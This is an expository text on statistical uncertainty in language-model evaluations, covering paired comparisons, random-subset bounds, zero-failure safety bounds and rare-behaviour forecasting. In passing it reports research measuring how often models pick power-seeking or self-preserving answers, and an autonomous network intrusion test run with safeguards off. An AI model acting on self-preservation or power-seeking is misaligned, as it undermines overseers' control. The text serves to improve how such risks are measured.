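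With only four domains or six areas of law, no formula can reliably estimate how much results vary between them. Lin and colleagues treated MMLU's four domains as fixed partly to avoid having to estimate that variation. In EU-Agent-Bench, all the requests in one area of law share a system prompt and a set of tools, so the margin of 9.3 points for GPT-4.1 applies only to new requests in the same six scenarios. Someone estimating how often the model would break EU law in other kinds of job would have only six observations, and would learn more from a seventh scenario than from another thousand variants of existing requests.

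## Comparisons in which shared difficulty cancels

Differences between questions, passages and subjects widen the interval for a model's accuracy on new questions, and more runs don't remove this effect. But these differences don't affect every quantity we can calculate from the same results. Suppose we toss the secretly chosen coin from the first section, which lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. After a thousand tosses, the share of heads will be close to 0.75 or 0.25, so its standard deviation is still about 0.25. But the difference between the share in the first 500 tosses and the share in the last 500 has a standard deviation of only 0.027, because the same coin produced both halves.

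### Weights that sum to zero

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any results X₁, X₂, … from an infinite exchangeable sequence, multiply each by a fixed weight aᵢ, and add them up. Given θ, every result has mean θ, so

E[Σ aᵢXᵢ | θ] = θ × Σ aᵢ.

If the weights sum to zero, this is zero whatever θ is. Variation in θ then adds nothing to the variance, which in general is

Var(Σ aᵢXᵢ) = E[θ(1 − θ)] × Σ aᵢ² + Var(θ) × (Σ aᵢ)².

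The second term comes from the mixture. In an average, the weights sum to 1, so all of Var(θ) remains. In the comparison of two halves, 500 weights are 1/500 and 500 are −1/500, so they sum to zero and the second term disappears. Unless θ is constant, no other sum makes it disappear.

The binomial formula ignores the dependence and uses μ(1 − μ) in place of E[θ(1 − θ)], which is never larger. For the two halves, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.032 instead of 0.027. Treating exchangeable results as independent therefore never makes the interval for a zero-sum comparison too narrow.

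### A full score from a random subset

An evaluator who can't afford all N questions of a benchmark might run a random n of them and use the average to estimate the full score. The error is the subset's average minus the full average. In this difference, each question in the subset has weight 1/n − 1/N and each of the others has weight −1/N, so the weights sum to zero. Their squares sum to (N − n)/(nN). For pass/fail results, Lin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α the error is no larger than

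√( (N − n)/(2nN) × ln(2/α) ).

They compared this bound with the MMLU results of their six models by calculating how much each model's score on random subsets differs from its full score. The table gives 95% errors in percentage points.

| Questions, out of 14,042 | Guaranteed | Observed, average of six models | Observed, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 | 5.85 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.14 | 2.86 | 2.99 |
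| 5,000 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With 5,000 questions, 36% of the benchmark, the evaluator knows the full score to within 1.54 points. The guarantee is cautious because it has to hold for any set of answers, and fewer than 1% of subsets exceeded it. The usual normal approximation for sampling without replacement gives a margin of

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) ),

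where p is the score. At p = 0.5 and n = 5,000 this is 1.11 points, the same as the worst observed error. The guarantee is useful for planning, before anyone knows p, but the normal margin is the better one to report afterwards.

Neither margin applies to the model's performance on new subjects, where the margin on MMLU was about 4 points. Both margins are for the score from one full pass through the benchmark. If the model's answers vary from run to run, that score is only an estimate of benchmark accuracy, with a standard error of up to 0.4 points.

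The proof treats the 14,042 questions as part of an infinite exchangeable sequence, which is doubtful when MMLU's subjects differ so consistently. The evaluator doesn't need this assumption. Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, bounded the error for any fixed list of numbers, with the random choice of subset as the only source of chance. His bound has 1 − (n − 1)/N where Lin and colleagues have 1 − n/N. For 5,000 MMLU questions, the two guarantees differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, tightened Serfling's bound for subsets of more than half the list. They also added a version that uses the variance of the list and so is tighter when the score is near 0% or 100%.

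So de Finetti's theorem explains why the hidden rate drops out, but shuffling the questions is enough to justify the interval. The evaluator has to assume exchangeability only if nobody chose the subset at random. If an evaluator runs out of money after the first 5,000 questions and the file lists them subject by subject, whole subjects will be missing and the error could be far larger than 1.5 points. If the order carries no information about difficulty, the bound still applies. The sequence needn't be infinite, since a 2024 theorem by Barber, which Lin and colleagues discuss, gives a bound only 0.03% wider for a finite exchangeable list of this length.

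### Two models on the same questions

A question that is hard for one model is often hard for another, so when both answer the same questions, some of the difficulty cancels from the difference between their scores. Suppose models A and B have success rates θ_A and θ_B on each question, and the evaluator makes R runs of each model on each of N questions. The variance of the gap between their scores, as an estimate of the gap over the whole population of questions, is

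( Var(θ_A − θ_B) + ( E[θ_A(1 − θ_A)] + E[θ_B(1 − θ_B)] )/R ) / N.

This is the formula for generalized accuracy applied to differences. Its first term expands to

Var(θ_A − θ_B) = Var(θ_A) + Var(θ_B) − 2 Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

An unpaired comparison calculates the standard error of the difference between two models' scores by squaring their separate standard errors, adding the squares and taking the square root. This leaves out the covariance between the scores, which is correct if the models answered different questions. If they answered the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones, the covariance is positive and the unpaired interval is too wide. Randomness between runs adds no covariance, because the two models use separate random numbers.

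If θ_A − θ_B is the same on every question, its variance is zero and only the randomness of the runs remains. Suppose A has its usual success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on the made-up benchmark, and B has 0.85 and 0.05 on the same questions, so B scores 5 points lower on average. Each model has Var(θ) = 0.16, and the variance within questions is 0.09 for A and 0.0875 for B. With 100 questions, the standard errors in points are as follows.

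| Runs per question, each model | A's own score | Gap, unpaired | Gap, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0 |

With five runs, the paired 95% margin is 3.7 points, so a measured gap of 5 points is clear evidence that A is better. The unpaired margin is 11.7 points, too wide to detect the difference. Because the gap is constant, the paired interval is also correct for the gap on exactly these 100 questions. Moving from benchmark to generalized accuracy tripled the standard error of A's own score, but it doesn't change the standard error of the gap.

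To calculate the paired standard error, the evaluator subtracts B's average from A's on each question, takes the standard deviation of the N differences, and divides by √N. If questions share passages, Miller applies the clustered formula to these differences. With one run per question, the calculation depends only on how many questions each model alone passed. If A alone passed 12 and B alone passed 5, the gap is (12 − 5)/√(12 + 5) ≈ 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the 1.96 threshold.

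Lin and colleagues point out that evaluators can also estimate the gap between two models from a random subset of questions. The difference on one question can be anything from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single result, so the guaranteed margin with 5,000 MMLU questions is 3.1 points. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the margin from the normal approximation is about 1.0 point.

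### Where repetition pays

Real models don't differ by a constant amount, so the value of repeated runs depends on how much of the variance remains after the shared difficulty cancels. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models, separating prediction noise (from the answers) from data noise (from the questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the paired standard error from prediction noise was typically at least twice that from data noise, which makes its variance at least four times as large.

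Wang also works out what this means for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that each score about 50%.

| Comparison | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 |

Either step alone helps only moderately, because it leaves the other source of noise in place. These thresholds apply to the measured gap, so if the true gap is 8 points, a test with a threshold of 8 points will detect it only about half the time.

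Miller uses a stricter standard, the smallest true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. His example has 198 questions and two models whose success rates are each uniform from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. He finds that going from one run to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, he takes Var(θ_A − θ_B) to be 1/9, when his assumptions make it 1/12. Correcting this changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8, a slightly larger improvement.

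The gains can be larger still when two versions of a model come from the same starting point. In one of Wang's examples, researchers applied two training methods to identical starting weights and tested both results on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis showed no clear difference between them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised that to 3.5. Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise.

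This is consistent with the LeetCode experiment, where unlimited repetition would have narrowed a model's interval by at most 23%. That interval was for one model's score, and repetition can't reduce the variance of a single score below Var(θ)/N. On LeetCode, Var(θ) was most of the total variance. For a paired gap, the floor is Var(θ_A − θ_B)/N, which may be far lower. To illustrate, we can take the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-Plus and vary the assumed correlation between the two models' success rates.

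| Correlation between θ_A and θ_B | Narrowing of the gap's interval from unlimited runs, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Repeated runs would narrow the interval for either model's own score by only 12% or 13%. On the same data, repeated runs can therefore be very valuable for comparing two models even when they are nearly worthless for estimating either model's score, but only if the models are closely matched question by question.

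Temperature also explains some of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3. In paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise was larger than prediction noise at 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while their total stayed about the same. Repeated runs should therefore help less at low temperatures, even in a paired comparison.

Zhou and colleagues paired their models but could not distinguish most neighbours in the ranking. Their method probably makes the pairs look somewhat harder to separate than they are, because their bootstrap counts run noise twice. This hardly affects the interval for a single score, but in a comparison where the differences between problems cancel entirely, it would make the interval 34% too wide with five runs per problem. Some of the unresolved pairs might separate if the standard error were calculated directly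 from the difference between the two models' scores on each problem.

Enough runs will also show that a model that passes each question 61% of the time is better than one that passes each question 60% of the time, but the evaluator still has to decide whether one point matters. The average may even favour the wrong model. Wang compares a model that passes each question 10% of the time with one that always passes half the questions and never passes the rest. The second has a much higher average, but a user who can check answers and keep trying will eventually solve every question with the first.

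### Dissimilar models and crowded leaderboards

Pairing does little to reduce the standard error when two models tend to fail on different questions, and can even increase it. If a third model, C, has θ = 0.1 wherever A has 0.9, and 0.9 wherever A has 0.1, their covariance is negative and Var(θ_A − θ_C) is 0.64. With five runs on each of 100 questions, the paired standard error is 8.2 points and the unpaired one is 6.0. The paired figure is still the correct one, because the gap between these models depends heavily on which questions the benchmark contains.

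Negative correlations between models' results are unusual. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 on the same multiple-choice questions for every pair among four models. If two of these models had equal scores, pairing would cut the standard error of their gap by 23% to 31%. These correlations are between single answers, and run noise lowers them, so the underlying success rates are probably more strongly correlated. Miller recommends that researchers publish the correlation for each pair so that readers can calculate the paired standard error from the two models' separate standard errors.

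Pairing helped less in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The models scored between 24% and 29%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical gap between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it.

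However, testing 15 pairs at the 5% level creates many opportunities for false positives. In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference among the six pairs 19% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs, and it reduced the rate to 4%. On the MMLU-Pro data, three of the five paired differences remain significant after this correction. With an unpaired test based on the published standard errors, only one would. Pairing therefore did matter at the stricter threshold needed to rank six models.

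A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show how much shared difficulty cancels, because that depends on the covariance between each pair of models. In the example above, A and B each have a 95% margin of about 8 points, and their bars overlap almost completely, although the paired test separates them. Shrinking the bars to match the paired result for A and B would make A and C look far better separated than they are. Wang notes that some leaderboards avoid the problem by comparing every model with one reference model or by merging all comparisons into a single rating, but both methods lose the information about particular pairs.

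A leaderboard can publish a table of paired standard errors, or a typical value if they are similar. The online tables for *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* list one for each benchmark beside the standard error of a single score. Wang found that with one run per question, the two are usually about equal. We would expect this if two models have nearly the same success rate on each question and half of each model's variance is run noise, because the shared difficulty cancels and the run noise of the two models adds up to the variance of one score. A reader who has only the single-model standard error can then multiply it by 1.96 to judge a gap, whereas the unpaired test would multiply it by 2.77. This rule fails for models that score near chance on multiple-choice tests, because different models' lucky guesses are mostly unrelated.

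Uncertainty can also be reported for the ranks themselves. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a method that uses scores on the same questions to give each model a set of possible ranks. The sets are designed to contain every model's true rank with a chosen probability, even if people check the leaderboard repeatedly as results come in. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee under repeated checking because each check is another chance for a misleading result.

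## What many runs without a failure establish

If a model passes all 1,000 runs of a safety test, the formulas in the previous sections give a standard error of zero, because they estimate uncertainty from differences between results and there are none. But a model that fails on average once in 2,000 runs would also pass all 1,000 about 61% of the time, so the evaluator can't conclude that the tested model never fails.

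### The rule of three

A model with failure rate φ passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − φ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − φ)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − φ) = −2.996. For small φ, ln(1 − φ) is close to −φ, so the bound is about

3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983. A thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

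Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, discuss a calculation by the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate.

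### A thousand runs in ten contexts

A context is anything that a group of runs shares, such as a question, a customer's database or a computer network. If an evaluator draws 1,000 contexts at random and makes one run in each, the runs are independent. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the overall failure rate, however much the contexts differ.

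Suppose the evaluator instead makes 100 runs in each of ten random contexts, and that the model always fails in some contexts and never fails in the rest. The other 99 runs in each context then have the same result as the first, so they add no information. If the model fails in a share π of all contexts, the probability of seeing no failures in the ten is (1 − π)^10, which falls to 5% at π of about 26%. After a thousand runs without a failure, the model could still fail every time in a quarter of contexts.

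More generally, let the model fail at rate φ in a share π of contexts and never in the others. A random context stays clean for R runs with probability 1 − π + π(1 − φ)^R. For m contexts, setting the m-th power of this to 0.05 gives the upper bound

π = (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) / (1 − (1 − φ)^R).

The overall failure rate is π × φ. The table shows what 1,000 clean runs allow under each design.

| Failure rate in failing contexts | Largest share failing, 1,000 contexts × 1 run | Largest share failing, 10 contexts × 100 runs | Largest overall failure rate, 10 contexts × 100 runs |
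|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 3% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 41% | 0.41% |
| 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

With 1,000 contexts, the largest overall rate is 0.3% in every row. With ten, the bound is nearly as low if failures are rare and widespread, but almost a hundred times higher if some contexts always fail and the rest never do. No mixing distribution gives a higher bound than this last case, because a context's chance of having no failures in R runs can't exceed its chance of having none in one run. An evaluator who assumes nothing about how failures are spread therefore has to calculate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of contexts, ignoring the number of runs.

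The thousand runs establish with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over these particular ten contexts is below 0.3%, although the bound for any one of them is 3%. As with accuracy, the bound for a fixed set of contexts can be much tighter than the bound for the population.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University prefer agents that fail on a fixed set of tasks to agents that fail unpredictably, because developers can identify the bad tasks and deal with them. But until someone has found those tasks, failures of this kind are the easiest to miss.

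### The prior near zero

An evaluator may want the probability that the next run fails, rather than a bound. By the predictive formula given earlier, n clean runs multiply the weight on each possible failure rate φ by (1 − φ)^n, and the evaluator then rescales the weights to sum to one. For 1,000 clean runs, the factor is 0.00004 at a failure rate of 1%, 0.37 at 0.1% and 0.99 at 0.001%. The runs nearly eliminate the weight on rates well above 1/n and barely change the weight on rates well below it. The forecast therefore depends on how much weight the evaluator placed near zero before the runs.

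| Belief before the runs | Chance of failure on the next run, after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| Beta distribution with a = b = 0.281 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 |

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they had to assess software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Software reliability researchers, including Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, developed a method for it called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Many priors fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

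Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Let w be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g, and let b be the higher rate that the tests are meant to rule out. After a clean record, the worst prior has only two points. It puts weight w at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining weight just above b, where an unsafe car has the best chance of surviving the tests. Each clean mile multiplies the odds in favour of the safe car by (1 − g)/(1 − b). To reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, the assessor needs about

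n = ln(19(1 − w)/w) / (b − g)

clean miles. Zhao and colleagues set b at the human rate and g at a hundredth of it. With w = 0.9, 69 million miles are enough; with w = 0.1, it takes 476 million. The rule of three's 275 million corresponds to a prior confidence of about one half, though the two kinds of "95%" mean different things. For an AI system with b = 0.3% and g = 0.003%, the same calculation gives about 250 clean runs for the confident assessor and 1,730 for the doubtful one.

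The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified, so an assessor who enters 90% without good reason will still get an overconfident answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify, because the machine-learning components can't be proved correct. An AI agent might have a similar subsystem, such as a short program that blocks any payment above a limit, but the language model offers no such basis. The method also can't support a bound below g, no matter how many runs pass without a failure, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates lower than that.

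The number of clean runs needed to justify a given confidence can depend heavily on the parts of a prior that are left unspecified. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, started with a prior that makes every failure rate equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 clean demands (occasions on which the software has to act) justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst possible distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries. With one set of boundaries, the worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. Software with that failure rate could plausibly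 pass many tests and still be too likely to fail in the next 46 demands.

Developers often fix a failure and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. With one failure on record, the original prior requires 9,229 demands in total, about twice as many as before, and the conservative priors require 52,000 to 63,000. The same caution would be appropriate for an AI company that patches each successful attack and then reports a clean run of tests.

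In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that logs that merge false alarms with missed dangers can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the logs conservatively.

### When a clean record becomes suspicious

All of these calculations assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for an assessor who doubts this. In their model, a failure may make another failure more likely on the next run, and in the extreme case the first result repeats forever. If the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, even 5%, worst-case confidence in the software rises with the number of runs without a failure, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero.

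Runs without a failure can lower confidence in the software. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the tests are sound and that the software fails once in 100,000 demands. The other 5% covers the possibility that the software fails more often but the tests pass everything. The assessor then sees a million demands with no recorded failure. Sound tests should have found about ten failures and had only a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none, while broken tests would always produce this record. The assessor should now be more than 99.9% sure that the tests are broken. Salako and Zhao mention that this could happen in practice if the test cases are unrepresentatively easy or the scoring misses failures.

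If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, because a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. Salako and Zhao show this in a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). With a 70% prior chance of perfection and a 5% chance of positive correlation, confidence approaches 93%. They consider perfection plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. In this respect, a language model that samples its words at random is more like a self-driving car.

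A few failures can eventually leave the car's assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the results aren't all copies of the first. An evaluator of language models can get part of this benefit without waiting for a real failure by adding known bad answers to the test and checking that the scorer catches them.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has never produced one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance and used it to predict failures in much larger samples. They call it the query's elicitation probability. It is the same as the hidden rate in earlier sections, except that it is the rate of harmful answers instead of passes. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer from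 the model's token probabilities, which let them measure rates far too small to show up in repeated runs.

Jones and colleagues forecast p, the elicitation probability expected for the riskiest of n queries, by assuming that −ln p shrinks as a power of n. Extreme value theory suggests this relationship for a common type of tail. They fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation set and extend it to larger n. For example, if p is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries, −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in n. The forecast for p is then about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

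They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For four versions of Anthropic's Claude, they used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given risk, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answered every query once. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the evaluation queries, whereas the method uses only the riskiest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

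| Forecast | Ten riskiest queries | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but much of that comes from a minority of bad misses, since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

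Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When no prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively.

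If 1,000 queries are each run once without a failure, the rule of three still allows for 300 failures in the next 100,000. Jones and colleagues can say more because they measure each query's probability of failure instead of counting failures, and because they assume a shape for the tail of the distribution. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a type that always extracts a harmful answer. A random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none of these, and its ten riskiest queries may show no sign that they exist, but 100,000 queries would produce about ten failures. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the evaluator, whereas attackers adapt. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation set, but a popular model answers billions.

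### Twelve successes on one network

When every run succeeds, the evaluator needs a lower bound on the success rate. At 95% confidence, that bound is 0.05^(1/n) after n successes in n independent runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The formula gives lower bounds of 78% and 76% for their respective success rates on this network.

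GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as unrelated. If the problem was unrelated, leaving the run out is reasonable. Counting the run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Even if it made only two attempts, luck is a poor explanation for why it did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models were equally good, all 14 results (12 from Astra and two from Sol) would be exchangeable, and the chance that both failures came from Sol would be 1 in 91.

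The runs establish much less about other networks. Zero Energy is a single context, so even if the institute had drawn it at random from all company networks, the worst-case formula with m = 1 would show only that the average success rate is above 5%, whether the institute made one run or twelve.

The institute didn't pick the network at random, and the network's design gives some reason to expect the model to succeed on others. Constantin reports that the institute spent five months building and securing it, and that, unlike earlier test networks, it has no planted way in. A model that can break into a hardened network can probably break into many weaker ones. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that the model's safeguards were off and that a setup error gave it a head start. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't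 show how much those conditions helped the model.

Results on other targets suggest that success rates vary widely between targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 security challenges based on real systems, or 38%. If its success rate were 38% on every target, it would have had a 1 in 41,000 chance of succeeding 11 times in a row on Zero Energy. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes an Anthropic model that solved one of the institute's earlier networks in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. This smaller comparison is weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large would arise by luck more than a third of the time if both networks were equally hard for the model.

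One success is enough to show that a model can break into a hardened network under the test conditions. The institute would learn more about how often the models would succeed on other networks by running them once on each of 12 new ones. Twelve successes on randomly chosen networks would put the average success rate above 78%, however much the networks differed. But at five months per network, that experiment would be far more expensive than repeating a run with a median cost of $168.

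## Intervals for small benchmarks and models with several levels

When a benchmark has few questions, an interval can be too narrow even if the evaluator has allowed for repeated runs. Suppose the five runs on each of the 100 questions in the made-up benchmark give the following results, which are close to what we would expect.

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
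| Number of questions | 30 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 30 |

The model passed 250 of its 500 runs. The 100 row averages have a standard deviation of 0.426, which gives a standard error of 4.26 points for generalized accuracy and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

A bootstrap over questions gives almost the same interval. The evaluator draws 100 questions with replacement from the 100 in the benchmark, keeps all five results for each question drawn, and calculates the score. A typical draw contains about 63 different questions, some of them more than once. After 10,000 draws, the interval is the range of scores left after discarding the 250 lowest and 250 highest. If the evaluator drew the 500 results individually, the bootstrap would reproduce the pooled interval of 45.6% to 54.4%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that avoids this mistake by resampling whole clusters, which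 keeps all the repeated answers to a question together.

Both procedures also work for Pass@k and Pass^k when there are at least k runs per question. With five runs per question, the unbiased estimate of Pass^2 for a question is 0 if it has zero or one pass, 0.1 if it has two, 0.3 if it has three, 0.6 if it has four and 1 if it has five. These estimates average 41.2% over the 100 questions, with a standard error of 4.4 points.

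### Fewer than a few hundred questions

The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation is too poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They give no exact cut-off because it depends on the circumstances.

One study simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with one result per question, drawing the true pass rates evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, coverage works out at 77% with ten questions and 50% with three.

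Much of the shortfall comes from models that pass or fail nearly every question. With 100 questions, coverage is 94% for a model with a true pass rate of 50%, but only 88% for one with a rate of 95%. If a model passes every question, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals, and others that extended past 100%, on real benchmarks of 20 and 15 questions.

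The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every pass rate θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of from the score. With 100 questions and a true pass rate of 95%, the interval contains the true rate 97% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, which usually makes it wider than necessary. A Bayesian alternative, called a credible interval, starts with a uniform prior on the pass rate. After s passes on N questions, the interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with a = 1 + s and b = 1 + N − s. The table applies all four methods to a 15-question benchmark.

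| 95% interval | 14 of 15 passed | 15 of 15 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 80.7% to 106.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70.2% to 98.8% | 79.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.1% to 99.8% | 78.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.8% to 98.4% | 79.4% to 99.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval had an advantage in the main simulation, which drew pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. This match guarantees that credible intervals have exactly the right coverage on average. When the researchers drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small benchmarks, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

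*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score. In its simulations of benchmarks with fewer than 100 items, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow, so an evaluator with 30 questions shouldn't expect the bootstrap to correct the normal approximation.

The Wilson formula requires independent results, as Chandrahas warns. Entering 250 passes out of 500 gives the pooled interval again. One approximate remedy is to first divide the number of results by the design effect. In the made-up benchmark this leaves about 140 results, and the Wilson interval for 70 passes out of 140 is 41.8% to 58.2%. The design effect is itself hard to estimate on a very small benchmark. If a model passes all five runs on all 15 questions, the cautious choice is to count 15 passes out of 15. Arawjo's software offers Wilson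 intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validating them to future work.

### Few clusters and paired models

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with clustered questions, where each cluster's pass rate varied around an overall rate. On small benchmarks, both the ordinary and the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. They know of no ready-made frequentist method for this case, but their comparison doesn't include the jackknife or a clustered interval with Student's t multiplier, both of which reduce this undercoverage.

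More questions don't help if they come from few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and checked how often each interval contained the score on the full pool.

| Templates | Problems from each | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
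|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

Qiu repeated the experiment with 40 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. A bootstrap over repositories had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same repository.

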